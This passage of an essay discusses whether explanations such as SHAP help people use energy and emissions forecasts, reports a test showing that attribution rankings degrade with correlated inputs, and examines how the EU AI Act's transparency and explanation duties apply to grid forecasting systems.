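No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations of energy forecasts improve people's decisions, so it is not yet known whether they help officials and operators. The closest evidence is Omura's small survey, which recorded people's opinions of the charts but not how they used them.

In a simple experiment, 90 operators could each look at 40 past days and decide how much reserve power to schedule. The forecasts for ten of those days would be badly wrong. A third of the operators would see only the forecast, a third would also see its attributions, and a third would see the forecast with attributions from a different day. The researchers would record the cost of each decision and how confident the operator was.

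Without the group given wrong attributions, a rise in confidence would be easy to mistake for a benefit. If both groups with charts become more confident but neither schedules reserves better, the charts only reassure people. If the operators with correct attributions do better on the ten bad days, the explanations help them notice errors.

### The case for publishing an imperfect explanation

The strongest argument for explanations in policy work is that they make errors visible. If Ma and colleagues had published only the R² of 0.9951, a reader would have had little to object to. The SHAP ranking puts land area second among the inputs, which alone is a good reason to suspect that the network partly works by telling large countries from small ones. Even an inexact explanation can raise such a suspicion, which an analyst can then check directly, for example by retraining the network without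 land area.

Explanations can also help people challenge a model, but those people have different needs. Analysts and officials want to understand the model well enough to use it and find its faults. People affected by a policy want to know why the government chose it and how to contest it. A SHAP plot may help the analysts, but it would do much less for a worker whose coal plant is closing, because officials weighed the model's output against budgets, jobs and other advice before making that decision. The worker also needs a record of how the officials used the model.

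The need to explain forecasts to the people affected by a decision is a reason to consider a simpler model from the start. If nobody can explain a network well enough to them, the analyst has to judge whether its extra accuracy makes up for that. For national emissions it often won't, because they can mostly be calculated by multiplying the use of each fuel by its emission factor and adding the results.

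### The case against: false confidence and a choice of answers

In *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino report a test that should worry people who rely on popular explanation methods. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, so they knew the inputs' true order of importance. The inputs were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

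On each dataset they trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They explained every model with four methods: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies) and permutation importance (which measures how much accuracy falls when one input's values are shuffled). They then compared the ten most important inputs with the true order, and repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

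With independent inputs, the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the true order was close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the correlation was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no real influence often took its place. Ranking the inputs would probably be even harder with energy data, because they are often much more strongly correlated.

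An important limit of Cickovic and Serafino's test is that it compares the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each model computes. When inputs are correlated, a faithful explanation of a good forecaster can differ from the true order, and their post doesn't separate such differences from errors in the explanation methods. This matters less for policy advice, because an adviser who asks what drives emissions wants the true order and gets a wrong one in both cases.

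Cickovic and Serafino warn that such rankings give people "a false sense of understanding". This is plausible, but they tested only the methods, not how people interpret the results. They recommend grouping related inputs and explaining the groups, and examining how a model's output responds to structured what-if changes. The scenarios of Ma and colleagues show that what-if changes also need care, because changing one input alone can describe a country that could not exist. Cickovic and Serafino work in the Bank's model review division, but their post gives their own views, not the Bank's.

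The freedom to choose a method is a separate problem, because an analyst can use it, even unintentionally, to reach a preferred conclusion. Suppose five correlated inputs matter equally, so each has a one-in-five chance of ranking first in each training run. An analyst who trains ten networks has an 89% chance of getting at least one in which a favoured input, such as the carbon price, ranks first. That network may be accurate, and its SHAP plot may describe it correctly. The analyst can also choose the baseline and the rule for missing inputs.

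A reporting checklist makes these choices visible, but only for the explanation the analyst chooses to publish. A ministry commissioning such a study could ask the analysts to fix the method, the baseline and the number of training runs before they see any results. It could also ask an outside team to repeat the explanation with different choices.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk. One is critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply, but only for AI systems that operators intend to use as "safety components". The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

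Whether this covers a load or solar forecaster depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, set out its interpretation. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the draft, a system can qualify either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. A forecaster that a supplier uses to buy the next day's electricity has no safety purpose, and a bad forecast mostly costs the supplier money.

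A forecaster that decides how much reserve power a grid holds is a harder case, because a bad error could contribute to a blackout. Even so, it would probably fall outside the entry in most cases. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, whereas a grid can hardly run without a load forecast. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's reading of the draft, also describes the entry as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions together. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that automatically disconnects customers or lines when it predicts an overload would be much more likely to count.

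If a forecasting system is high-risk, Article 13 requires its provider to design it so that the organisation using it (the deployer) can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article doesn't mention SHAP or any other explanation method, set a standard of faithfulness, or require an explanation of every forecast. It requires the provider to inform the deployer, but not the public.

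Article 86 gives individuals affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision relied on a high-risk system and had legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is not the same as a list of attributions. The article excludes high-risk systems listed under critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power because of a high-risk forecaster has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

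These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date, along with 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in late June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). (The Parliament's page dates the adoption to 29 May, which is probably a slip.)

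One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law, but no such standard exists yet for transparency. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time.

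National emissions models are less likely than grid forecasters to fall under the Act, because none of the eight areas in Annex III covers advice on climate policy. A government could adopt all of Ma and colleagues' recommendations without any duty under Article 13 or 86 to explain the network behind them. Outsiders can examine such a model only as far as its developers, or the ministry that commissioned it, choose to publish the data, code and explanation.
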